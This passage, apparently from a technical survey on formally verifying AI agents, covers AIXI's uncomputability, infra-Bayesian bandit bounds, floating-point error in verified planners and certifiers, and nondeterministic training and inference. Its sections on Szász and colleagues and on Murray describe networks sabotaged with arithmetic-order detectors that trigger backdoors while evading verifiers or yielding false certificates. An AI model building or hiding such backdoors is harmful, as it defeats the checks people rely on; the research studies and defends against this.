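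The strictest distance compares actions. If a program had a small enough probability of taking a wrong action at each step, its expected reward would be close to AIXI's in every environment, although the errors would add up over time. No program can keep that probability small enough. Suppose there are three actions and, after every history, a randomised program has at least a 0.7 probability of picking an action that AIXI's specification permits. Any action with a probability above 0.3 must then be permitted, and at least one action must have a probability of at least 1/3. A second program could search through the first program's possible coin flips until it found an action with a probability above 0.3, and then take it. The second program would refine AIXI exactly, which is impossible.

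Closeness in value is a less demanding requirement. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value under $\xi$ is always within $\varepsilon$ of the best. AIXI's main theorem holds almost unchanged for a program with such a policy, because no agent can beat the program's average reward by $\varepsilon$ or more. But Leike and Hutter construct a universal computer for which no program is $\varepsilon$-optimal even at $\varepsilon=1/9$. They give half of the prior weight to an environment in which the agent can face a test at any step $n$. One action then gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the $n$th program halts, and if it doesn't, the environment ends. The two actions differ in value by at least 1/8, so a program within 1/9 of the best would have to choose the better one, which would solve the halting problem. They prove this only for specially built universal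 computers.

A program whose average value is close to AIXI's can also do much worse than AIXI in the actual environment. Suppose two environments have equal weight and the agent acts once. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and action 2 does the reverse. Both actions have an average value of 0.5, so a program that takes action 2 is at distance 0 from an AIXI that takes action 1. If the first environment is the real one, the program gets 0 and AIXI gets 1. A guarantee about a particular environment therefore requires a bound on the reward lost in that environment.

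Such a bound is easy to get when the environment is known, computable and certain never to end. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards more than 51 steps ahead contribute less than 0.005 to the value, so a program can ignore them and still come within 0.01 of the best. This proves computability but does not give a practical method, because with three actions and two possible percepts, a direct search over 51 steps would cover about $5\times10^{39}$ futures. AIXI is uncomputable because its class of hypotheses includes every possible program, not because its horizon is infinite.

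### What infra-Bayesianism offers as a specification

Restricting the class makes the agent computable, but it also makes the class less likely to contain the real environment. The problem is worst when the environment contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game and each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. The strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself be outside the class. If so, at least one player's assumption about the other is false.

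Infra-Bayesianism deals with this by letting a hypothesis give a set of distributions for each action, as in the models of Appel and Kosoy, rather than a single distribution. Such a set must be closed and convex, and is called a credal set. Wyeth and Hutter show that AIXI's own beliefs can be read in this way. Suppose AIXI's mixture gives the next bit probability 0.4 of being 0 and 0.4 of being 1, with 0.2 missing because some programs stop printing. The credal set then contains every distribution that gives 0 and 1 each a probability of at least 0.4.

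In Kosoy and Pathak's setting, the agent knows the class of hypotheses but not the true one, $h^*$. When it picks option $x$, the adversary must choose from the credal set $h^*(x)$. Let $v^*(x)$ be the minimum average reward of option $x$ over the distributions in that set. If the agent picks $x_t$ in round $t$, sees the outcome $y_t$ and receives the reward $r(x_t,y_t)$, its regret over $T$ rounds is

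$$R_T=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\max_x v^*(x)-r(x_t,y_t)\big)\Big]$$

The specification requires $R_T$ to stay below a stated bound for every hypothesis in the class and every adversary who keeps to that hypothesis. This fits refinement well because McIver and Morgan use the same minimum for free choices, and because the guarantee still holds if the real environment allows only some of the distributions in $h^*(x)$. The specification still assumes that the real environment fits within at least one hypothesis, but this is weaker than assuming that it matches one in detail.

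The specification is also weaker than a bound on ordinary regret. Suppose option A has an average reward of 0.5, and the true hypothesis only limits option B's average to between 0.4 and 0.9. An agent that always takes A has zero regret under this specification, even if B in fact gives 0.9 every time. Experiments by Aryal and colleagues show a similar drawback. Measured against the best policy for the actual environment, their infra-Bayesian agent matched or beat ordinary Bayesian agents when risky worlds were common, but had much higher regret when the world was mostly safe.

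Several algorithms have proven regret bounds. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced IUCB, whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$ for a large class of problems, but gave no guarantee about its computing time. Appel and Kosoy extended regret bounds to problems with several states, again without an efficient algorithm.

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient agent for a special case, in which options and outcomes each form a ball in ordinary space and both the rewards and the hypotheses' constraints are linear. Their agent keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of options and average outcomes it has evidence for. It scores each option by the worst reward over all outcomes, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count less. It plays the option with the best score until the average outcome is too far from the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and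 scores the options again. Over $T$ rounds, it can enlarge the ellipsoid only about $\log T$ times, and its total regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of order $T^{2/3}$, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it using their notes. Over a million rounds, ignoring the other factors, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as letting the outcomes form a simplex, the set of probability vectors over finitely many results. In another example, finding the best option is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning the hypothesis is still hard. A specification can therefore be computable even though no practical program can satisfy it.

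### What proof assistants have checked

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have formalised AIXI or any infra-Bayesian theorem in a proof assistant, though the groundwork for AIXI exists. *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, a page in Lean's package index, Reservoir, describes a library that covers Solomonoff induction and several later results on prediction. The library includes a counterexample to a lemma in the published proof of one of these later results. Mayer's theorem is the closest result from Kosoy's research programme, but it concerns measures of complexity rather than agents.

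Formalising AIXI would confirm theorems about an agent that nobody can build. Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound would be more useful in a chain of proof because it applies to an algorithm that can run. They assume rational inputs, count running time in bit operations, and show that solving each round's optimisation problem approximately leaves the growth rate of regret unchanged.

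## What does floating-point arithmetic do to the proof?

The verified multiplicative-weights program avoids rounding by using exact fractions, but these tend to get longer with every multiplication. Nearly all neural networks and most other numerical programs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and lose the rest. Proofs for link 4 of the chain must account for the lost digits, and such proofs now exist for some planning and control programs. Neural networks are harder to verify, and several well-known tools for doing so prove properties of an idealised network rather than the one that runs.

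### Why the order of additions matters

A floating-point number is a whole number with a limited count of binary digits, multiplied by a power of two. Single precision, the default in the main machine-learning libraries, allows 24 digits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, but just above that it has only the even ones. A processor that adds 1 to $2^{24}$ must therefore return either $2^{24}$ or $2^{24}+2$. Both are equally close, and the usual rule for ties picks $2^{24}$. In single precision, then,

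$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}=0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{24}-2^{24})+1=1$$

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses sums like this one to attack verification tools. Double precision has 53 binary digits, so this sum gives 1 in both orders, but the order changes the result again at $2^{53}$.

The order of addition makes no difference with real numbers, so programmers and libraries rearrange sums freely. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many threads and then combines the partial sums. The grouping can change with the library, the chip, or the number of inputs the program handles at once. These changes alter the last few digits of the result and are one source of variation between runs.

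### How large a gap the agent needs

Under IEEE 754, the standard that most processors follow, the computed sum of two numbers is the exact sum, correctly rounded. As long as nothing overflows, it equals $(x+y)(1+\delta)$, where $|\delta|$ is at most the unit roundoff $u$. For single precision $u=2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006. In a sum of $n$ terms, each term passes through at most $n-1$ additions, so the computed sum $\hat s$ and the exact sum $s$ satisfy

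$$|\hat s-s|\;\le\;\big((1+u)^{n-1}-1\big)\sum_i|x_i|\;\approx\;(n-1)\,u\sum_i|x_i|$$

This holds for any order of the additions, as does a nearly identical bound for sums of products. Murray (2026) applies the bound for sums of products to neural networks in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

Suppose each of the agent's estimates is a sum of 1,000 terms whose absolute values total 100. In single precision, each computed estimate is within about $999\times2^{-24}\times100\approx0.006$ of the exact one. Two estimates can be off in opposite directions, so the program is certain to rank two actions correctly only if their exact values differ by more than about 0.012. It will rank 0.7 above 0.3, but it might rank 0.700 and 0.705 in either order. In double precision, the error is at most about $10^{-11}$. In half precision, which has 11 binary digits, the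 bound is about 63, which is too large to be useful. These are worst cases, and real errors are usually much smaller because upward and downward roundings partly cancel.

The program therefore refines "pick an action whose value is within 0.012 of the highest", but not "pick an action with the highest value". Whether the weaker specification is enough depends on the theorem that relies on it. If the exact sums are the optimal values of a task with discount factor 0.9, then giving up at most 0.012 at every step lowers the total discounted reward by at most $0.012/(1-0.9)=0.12$.

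Floating-point arithmetic also undermines a step in the derivation of the agent's loop, which assumed that any two real numbers can be put in order. Floating-point formats include a value called NaN, "not a number", which results from operations such as $0\times\infty$. Every size comparison with NaN is false. If the first estimate in the array is NaN, the program never finds a better action, so it returns action 0 however good the others are. The proof must show that no NaN reaches the array.

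### A planner that rounds outwards

Errors are easier to handle if the program tracks them as it runs. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) does this for programs that calculate the highest or lowest probability of reaching a goal in a known MDP. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's earlier verified solvers used exact arithmetic and were slower than floating-point tools.

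Value iteration, the usual method for this task, can stop far from the correct answer even with exact arithmetic. Suppose an agent at each step stays where it is with probability 0.9999, reaches its goal with probability 0.00005 and fails with probability 0.00005. Its chance of eventual success is 0.5. Value iteration starts from 0, and its first update gives 0.00005. A program that stops when an update changes the value by less than 0.0001 would stop there and report 0.00005. Discounting would guarantee a known rate of convergence, but this task has no discount.

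Interval iteration keeps two estimates for each state, a lower one that starts at 0 and an upper one that starts at 1. If the outcome is already settled in a state, both start at the true value. When the agent wants to maximise its chance of success, the method updates both estimates with value iteration's rule, leaving out the rewards and the discount factor. The true probability always lies between the two estimates. In the example the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 per update, so it takes about 138,000 updates to get below one in a million, but if the program stops earlier, the gap still shows how uncertain the answer is. If the agent can move back and forth between two states forever, the upper estimate of each can stay at 1 because the other's is 1, so the program has to merge such states before it starts.

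Kohlen and colleagues first used real numbers in Isabelle to prove that the estimates always enclose the true probability, and that after the preprocessing the gap between them falls below any chosen size within a number of updates that they calculate. They then wrote the algorithm as a nondeterministic loop, without specifying when it stops. The estimates are valid after any number of updates, so the proof holds for any stopping test, including one affected by rounding.

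The next step is a data refinement from real numbers to double-precision ones. Rounding makes it impossible to require the two to be equal, as an ordinary abstraction relation would. Instead, a floating-point number $f$ represents a real number $r$ in the array of lower estimates if $0\le f\le r$, and in the array of upper estimates if $f\ge r$. Modern processors can round in a chosen direction, so the program rounds down when it updates a lower estimate and up when it updates an upper one. With three decimal places, $\tfrac13\times\tfrac12$ would become 0.166 in the lower array and 0.167 in the upper one. The condition $0\le f$ ensures that multiplying lower bounds gives another lower bound. Without it, $-2$ would be allowed as a lower bound for 1, but $(-2)\times(-2)=4$ is not a lower bound for $1\times1$. The relation also excludes NaN, and the proof rules out $0\times\infty$ using the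 fact that transition probabilities are positive.

The last refinements replace the abstract MDP with the arrays used by an existing analysis tool, mcsta, and generate LLVM code. All the steps combine into one theorem: given a well-formed MDP, the LLVM program returns two arrays, which hold lower and upper bounds on the true probability for every state. The gap between the bounds limits the error, so nobody has to work out in advance how large the rounding errors could get. If the interval for one action is 0.69 to 0.70 and for another 0.71 to 0.72, the second is better regardless of rounding.

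The verified code was about as fast as two unverified versions, one in C and one in C#, on 49 benchmark problems with one million to 100 million states. It used about 20% more memory than the C# version. Kohlen and colleagues did not prove that the gap between the estimates closes in floating-point arithmetic, because rounding outwards could keep them apart. In all 49 tests, though, the gap fell below the target of one in a million.

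The trusted base includes mcsta's parser and preprocessing code, the LLVM compiler, and a short piece of code that converts probabilities from fractions to floating-point numbers. The conversion code turns the numerator and denominator, which can be 64-bit integers, into floating-point numbers and then divides them twice, rounding down once and up once. Integers above $2^{53}$ may not fit exactly into double precision, so converting them could round in the wrong direction, which leaves a small gap at the point where the proof's guarantee about rounding begins.

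### From a control formula to machine numbers

HELIX, the verified compiler for control formulas, handles a different problem. Its users want fast numerical code, which often requires rearranging sums and splitting matrices into blocks that suit the processor. These changes are correct for real numbers but can be incorrect for floating-point numbers.

Zaliva and colleagues deal with this by doing the algebra first. SPIRAL, an unverified system developed over some 20 years, chooses the rearrangements. HELIX repeats each one in Rocq and proves that it preserves the formula's meaning. SPIRAL can stay out of the trusted base because an incorrect rearrangement would have no proof. HELIX does this work with exact numbers, so the ordinary laws of algebra apply. It switches to floating-point numbers only after it has also turned the formula into a program with loops and memory. The numerical analysis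 therefore has to cover only one fixed order of operations.

That analysis covers only the robot example, but the compiler passes that follow it are general. They produce a data structure representing an LLVM program, which HELIX then prints as text for an ordinary LLVM compiler. The result depends on the printer and on Vellvm, a separate project's formal model of LLVM. Rinard found one of Axon's bugs in the same kind of component as the printer.

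An expert can do the analysis by hand for a formula with a few dozen operations, but a neural network may have millions, and its coefficients come from training rather than from a designer.

### The network in the proof and the network that runs

The ideal network is a neural network treated as a function on real numbers. The deployed network is that function as a particular program computes it on particular hardware. Most verification tools calculate the range of outputs that the ideal network can produce for a range of inputs. Careful tools round outwards, as the planner does, so that their own rounding errors can't invalidate the result.

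This is enough for the planner, because its user wants to know the true probability. But an agent acts on the output of the deployed network, which comes from a separate calculation with its own rounding errors. A tool is sound for a network if everything it confirms is true of that network. Szász and colleagues prove that a tool can be sound for the ideal network but not for the deployed one.

The counterexample uses the numbers 1, 1 and $\omega=2^{24}$ in single precision. A verifier that adds $(1+1)+\omega$ makes no rounding error and gets an interval containing only $\omega+2$, the correct real value. If the deployed network computes $(\omega+1)+1$, rounding removes each 1 and the result is $\omega$, outside the interval. Sorting the numbers first does not solve the problem, because adding them from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest possible result. For $\omega$, 1.25,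 1.25 and 1.25, that order gives $\omega+6$, while the reverse order gives $\omega+4$. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard.

They then built networks that exploit the difference. They started from a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a detector, a neuron whose output depends on how the machine adds numbers. When the detector gives an unexpected value, it switches on a backdoor that makes the network misclassify its inputs. With a detector for precision, the network got 98.11% of test images right in one precision and 0.11% in the other. With a detector for the order of additions, it got 0.11% right when PyTorch on a graphics processor handled the images one at a time, and 98.11% in batches of ten.

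The test covered eight verifiers. Here $\omega$ is $2^{24}$ in single precision or $2^{53}$ in double precision.

| What the detector adds, in the written order | Result in that order | Verifiers that missed the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| $\omega$, $1$, $-\omega$ | 0 at the matching precision, 1 at a higher one | All eight |
| Four times $\omega/4$, then 1, then four times $-\omega/4$, all repeated 15 times | 0 | None |
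| 512 times $2/512$, then $\omega$, $-\omega$ | 2 | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| 512 times 1, then $\omega$, $-\omega$ | 512 | All eight |

DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono detected the backdoor in the third row, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck because those methods don't guarantee detection. None of the eight combinations of library, processor and batch size they tried triggered the backdoor in the last row. They argue that verifiers should detect it anyway because a different environment could trigger it.

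The precision test is a little harsh, because a user could in principle tell a verifier which precision to assume. The order tests are harder to dismiss, because few users know in what order their library adds numbers, and the PyTorch result shows that changing the batch size can change that order.

All these networks are sabotaged, so they show what an untrusted supplier of weights could do. Networks from ordinary training seem far less sensitive. Manino, Farias and colleagues translated a set of competition problems about networks into C and checked 208 properties that had known counterexamples in the ideal network. For 206 of them, a counterexample still worked in the C version.

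### Verifying the C code directly

That translation was part of a larger test of general-purpose software verifiers, which reason about floating-point operations exactly. If the deployed network is a program, such a verifier could check it directly, without using the ideal network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs with known or strongly supported answers, to measure how well this works.

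One of the simplest programs contains the function $x/(1+|x|)$, which some networks use in their neurons. On real numbers it never decreases as $x$ grows, but in single precision it gives 0.9375 for $x=15$ and about 0.93749994 for $x=15.000003$. A correct verifier should report that the program can violate the property. Other programs contain single layers or complete networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

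Eight verifiers had 15 minutes for each program. On average they gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3% and none for the rest. CBMC solved the most, with 371 right answers, but it also reported 121 errors that don't exist. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, got 162 right and none wrong. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. Some false alarms arose because the verifiers did not have the code for functions such as the exponential. Supplying that code removed nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on programs that use those functions.

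The results for agents are especially poor. The set includes 296 properties of small control networks from reinforcement learning, for tasks such as balancing a pole or docking a spacecraft. CBMC settled 80 of them, and the other seven verifiers settled none. Progress has been uneven. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 of the 912 programs but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors. Verifying the code directly removes the gap between the ideal and deployed networks, but for now it works only for very small networks.

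### Adding the rounding error to the certificate

A more practical approach keeps the proof about the ideal network and adds a bound on the distance between the two. James Tobler, Hira Taqdees Syeda and Toby Murray supplied the starting point in 2025 with a formally verified robustness certifier. It checks whether a network's choice stays the same for every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of a given input $x$. If the network scores actions, let $m_j(x)$ be the score of its preferred action minus the score of action $j$. The certifier calculates a Lipschitz constant $L_j$, the most that this gap can change per unit of distance, and accepts $x$ if

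$$m_j(x)>L_j\,\varepsilon\quad\text{for every other action } j$$

The certifier uses exact fractions throughout, so it makes no rounding errors itself, but this makes it slow. Part of the calculation takes tens of hours for the largest network tested, which classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and has about 1.8 million weights. The certifier's guarantee also covers only the ideal network.

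Murray tested whether the rounding matters. The certifier overestimates a network's sensitivity, which might leave enough slack to absorb the rounding. For normally trained networks, it almost does. There are false certificates, but only for distances of about 0.000002 or less, whereas a typical $\varepsilon$ in these tests is 0.1 to 0.3. A search among ordinary images found none at the usual distances.

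The slack does not protect against someone who controls the weights. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in one layer of a digit classifier and adjusted the next layer to cancel the effect. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in single precision the large values cause rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. The same change to the CIFAR-10 network produced at least 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

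A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve this, because the deployed network doesn't have one. Two inputs can be as close together as the format allows and still fall on different sides of a rounding step. Murray therefore keeps the ideal network's constant and subtracts the rounding separately:

$$\hat m_j(x)-L_j\,\varepsilon-(E_{\text{centre}}+E_{\text{ball}})>0$$

Here $\hat m_j(x)$ is the gap that the deployed network computes. $E_{\text{centre}}$ limits how far rounding can move the gap at $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ does the same for any input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The proof goes from the deployed network to the ideal one at $x$, moves to the other input using the Lipschitz constant, and returns to the deployed network there. Suppose the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, $L_j\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and each error bound is 0.02. Then 0.06 of the gap is left over, so the choice is safe. With error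 bounds of 0.06, the certifier would not certify the choice, although the ideal network passes.

The error bounds build up layer by layer. If $D_\ell$ limits the error after layer $\ell$, then

$$D_\ell=\alpha_\ell\,D_{\ell-1}+\beta_\ell,\qquad D_0=0$$

where $\alpha_\ell$ is slightly more than the factor by which the layer's weights can stretch an error, and $\beta_\ell$ covers the layer's own new rounding errors. A separate check rules out overflow. If the user can also run the network in double precision before deployment, measuring the actual difference gives tighter bounds.

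The table shows the percentage of test inputs that each check accepts for networks deployed in single precision.

| Network | Ideal network only | With rounding bounds | With measurements too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| HIGGS-1024 | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

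The loss is small on most of these networks. CIFAR-10 is the exception because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the input, and its inputs are very large compared with the $\varepsilon$ in its test. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since EMNIST-ByClass has the same hidden layers and loses very little. In half precision, the method certifies nothing. It also rejects every false certificate Murray had found, and accepts no images for the sabotaged networks at the usual distances.

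Each check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a one-off calculation that takes a few seconds to about three minutes per network. Murray knows of only one other public tool of this kind for networks of this size, ERAN, which includes DeepPoly. Even with generous settings, ERAN lost most of its certificates to rounding on three of five image networks.

The largest network in the evaluation, HIGGS-1024, has about 4.2 million weights. Certifiers of the same type that don't account for the network's rounding have handled networks with billions of parameters, so accounting for rounding still greatly limits the size of the networks that can be certified. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The theory also assumes standard rounding, which real software doesn't always use. TensorFlow, for example, replaces extremely small single-precision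 results with 0, so the experiments ran the networks in NumPy instead. An appendix extends the theory to this case without a machine-checked proof.

This method partly answers Szász and colleagues, who expected that a tool sound for deployed networks would need strong assumptions about the environment to be practical. The user still has to state the precision. The error bound doesn't depend on the order of additions, although the Rocq proof fixes one order. For the hardest detector, which adds 512 ones, $\omega$ and $-\omega$, the bound for a sum allows an error of about 1,026. That covers every result the detector could produce in any order, so a certifier that used this bound would not miss the backdoor.

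### Making the order irrelevant, or fixing it

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem of order. It stores every number as a whole number of small units, so additions are exact unless they overflow, and only conversions and multiplications round. In the agent's sum, the absolute values total 100, so no partial sum can go far outside the range from −100 to 100. A 32-bit number can cover −128 to 128 in units of $2^{-24}$. Converting the 1,000 terms then causes a total error of at most $1000\times2^{-25}$, or about 0.00003, compared with 0.006 for single-precision floating point. However, someone has to prove such a range for every quantity in the network, and a range wider than necessary wastes digits. Szász and colleagues point to existing work on sound fixed-point networks but don't measure its overhead or say how large those networks are.

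The other option is to fix the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues prove that if a verifier adds numbers in the same order and precision as the deployed network and rounds outwards, its intervals contain the deployed network's results. A good order can also reduce the error. If the agent's program adds its 1,000 terms in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, each term goes through 10 additions instead of up to 999, and the error bound falls from 0.006 to 0.00006.

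This works only if the verifier uses the exact order in which the library does its arithmetic, and the library keeps to that order even when another would be faster. Szász and colleagues did not build such a verifier, so they don't report how much computation it would need or how large a network it could handle. Each proof would hold for only one combination of network, library, processor and batch size, and the network would have to be checked again if a library update regrouped even a single sum.

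## Which model does a proof cover when training is not repeatable?

Murray's certificates start from a finished file of weights. Rerunning the training program that produced the file usually produces a different one. Link 7 of the chain therefore requires either proving a property of one particular file or showing why a theorem about training applies to it.

### Why two runs differ

Some of the variation is deliberate. A training program draws random starting weights, shuffles its examples and may randomly switch off neurons or distort images. A developer can repeat these choices by reusing the pseudorandom generator's seed. This works reliably only on the same platform, because different chips and libraries can turn the same seed into different numbers.

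The rest comes from rounding, which can change with the order of additions. That order can depend on the library, the chip and the number of inputs handled at once, as well as on which GPU thread finishes first and how many GPUs share the work. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further causes. Some chips round once when they compute $a\times b+c$ and others twice, and some replace numbers very close to zero with 0.

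Early in training, such tiny differences grow. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all randomness from training, copied a network, changed the copy slightly and trained both in the same way. Changing a single weight early enough reliably led to a different solution, meaning that mixing the two finished networks' weights gave a worse network than either. The effect faded quickly as training went on, and networks that had already had a long first training were far more stable.

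This may be why the source of the variation seems to matter little. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen, who found that all the sources they examined had similar effects on the result. It also cites Pham and colleagues, who found that the deliberate choices alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 10.8%.

### How far apart two runs end up

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a one-billion-parameter language model. They repeated a published training run twice on their own machines, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The distance between the first rerun's final weights and the original's was 94.4% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds.

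The distance between two models' weights can be misleading, because reordering a network's neurons changes the weights file but not what the network computes. Chang and colleagues therefore also compared behaviour. They gave every model the same further training, which included refusing harmful requests, then measured how often each model refused each of 3,212 prompts.

| What two models have in common | Correlation of refusal rates |
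|---|---|
| The same first training run | 0.985 |
| The same seed and data, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different seeds | 0.814 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Reusing the seed therefore recovered less than a fifth of the similarity between two models that share a run. The reruns' loss on unseen text stayed close to that of the published runs, so the difference would not have shown up in the usual measure of training quality. The further training was much more repeatable. When Chang and colleagues repeated it from the same model and seed, but divided the work differently among the GPUs, the correlation was 0.9999. This is consistent with the stability Kwok and colleagues found in networks that had already been through a long first training.

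These results come from models that are small by 2026 standards, and the reruns used only one set of training data. But they show that "the model trained with this recipe and this seed" may not identify a single model.

### What a proof can be about

Let $W$ be the weights that a training run produces and $G$ the set of weights with some desired property, for instance that no estimate is off by more than 0.1. A proof can establish one of these statements:

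$$\begin{aligned}\text{procedure:}&\quad W\in G\ \text{ for every run that follows the procedure}\\ \text{distribution:}&\quad \Pr(W\in G)\ge 1-\delta\\ \text{file:}&\quad w\in G\ \text{ for one particular file } w\end{aligned}$$

A proof about the training procedure covers the user's model if that procedure produced it. Variation between runs doesn't matter, because the proof covers every run. But useful properties that hold for every run are hard to find. Certigrad's theorem, for example, covers every run of its training program but doesn't rule out a useless model.

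A proof about the distribution gives a user good reason to trust the next run before it starts. After the run, its weights either have the property or don't. The user can still reasonably be $1-\delta$ confident that they do, if the weights came from a single run and the user knows nothing else about them.

A proof about a model file covers every copy of that file, no matter who trained the model or how, even if nobody could repeat the training. It doesn't carry over to the next version of the model, and it covers a deployed network only if that network runs with the arithmetic named in the proof.

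### Keeping the best of 20 runs

Suppose a theorem guarantees that at most 5% of training runs produce an agent with badly wrong estimates. A developer trains 20 agents independently and keeps the one that looks best. The chance that at least one of the 20 is bad can be as high as

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

If "best" means the highest predicted reward, an agent that wildly overestimates its rewards will look best. In the worst case, the developer picks a bad agent whenever there is one, so the chance of choosing one is 64% instead of 5%. A score unrelated to the errors would leave the chance at 5%, and a score that exposed them would lower it. The theorem gives no information about which case applies.

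The developer can repair the guarantee by limiting each run's failure probability to 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any failure among 20 runs to at most 5%, whether or not the runs are independent. This stricter limit can have little effect on the bound, because many bounds depend on the failure probability $\delta$ only through $\log(1/\delta)$, which rises from about 3 to 6 as $\delta$ falls from 5% to 0.25%. The developer can also use a bound like MLCert's, which covers every network in a class at once. Its 1% chance of failure comes from the choice of training examples, so picking among networks trained on those examples does not increase it. A third option is to test the chosen agent on fresh data.

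Fixing the seed doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can try 20 seeds and publish only the winner. Anyone who repeated the published run would get exactly the published weights. To keep the 5% figure, the developer would have to commit to a seed in advance, for example by taking it from a future lottery draw.

### Same file, different answers

A certificate can specify one set of weights by including a cryptographic hash of the weight file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The hash doesn't determine what the weights compute, though, because that also depends on the software and hardware.

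For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a language model with 235 billion parameters. The lab set the model to choose the highest-scoring next word-piece every time, much as the agent in the running example picks the highest estimate. The model still gave 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 word-pieces, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

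Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation in a language model's answers to the order in which GPU programs add numbers. That order changes with the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together, which depends on how many other people are using it. The usual explanation, that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, hardly ever applies when a model is answering questions, because the programs involved already combine their threads' results in a fixed order for a given batch size. The lab's remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For instance, one always cuts a sum over 1,000 items into pieces of 256, with 232 left over, instead of choosing the number of pieces to suit the load. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

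In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the improved kernels, compared with 26 seconds normally. The inference system SGLang later reduced the slowdown from about 62% to 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The slowdown can be greater when only some requests need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that handled 11 requests at 931 tokens per second, but slowed to 415 for the whole batch when one request needed a repeatable answer. The paper's system instead generates answers at full speed, checks the ones that must be repeatable, and redoes any part that comes out differently.

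Batch-invariant kernels may still give different results on another chip or library version. Changing the arithmetic can remove some of these differences. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) stores a model's numbers as 8-bit integers with scale factors that are powers of two. The order of the additions then makes no difference, as in fixed-point arithmetic, and multiplying by a power of two normally causes no rounding. Two different GPU kernels gave identical answers to all eight test prompts at each of three model sizes, up to 14 billion parameters, whereas they agreed on none of the prompts with the original scale factors.

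Repeatable inference also matters for theorems about reinforcement learning, many of which assume that the policy that collects experience is the one that training updates. But developers often use one program to generate answers and another to train, and if the two round differently, they compute different policies. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, this mismatch made the reward collapse partway through training. Making the two programs agree bit for bit prevented the collapse, although so did a standard statistical correction.

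### Repeating the training itself

Someone who wants to use a theorem about a training procedure needs evidence that the procedure produced a given file. Rerunning the procedure and getting the same file is the most direct evidence.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh made training repeatable across three types of NVIDIA GPU in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer computes in double precision and rounds each intermediate result to single precision, which removes most differences between chips. Rounding fails to remove a difference when two chips' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If one computes 0.70499 and the other 0.70501, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.70 and 0.71. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded results near a boundary, and an auditor with a different chip copies those decisions.

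Both sides also store hashes of the weights in a Merkle tree, in which each entry is a hash of the entries below it. If the top hashes match, so do all the saved weights. If not, the two sides can work down the tree to find the first saved weights that differ, and a judge needs to repeat only the stretch of training just before them. The method reproduced the full training of a 23-million-parameter image classifier and the fine-tuning of the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Training took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal, and the rounding records for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step.

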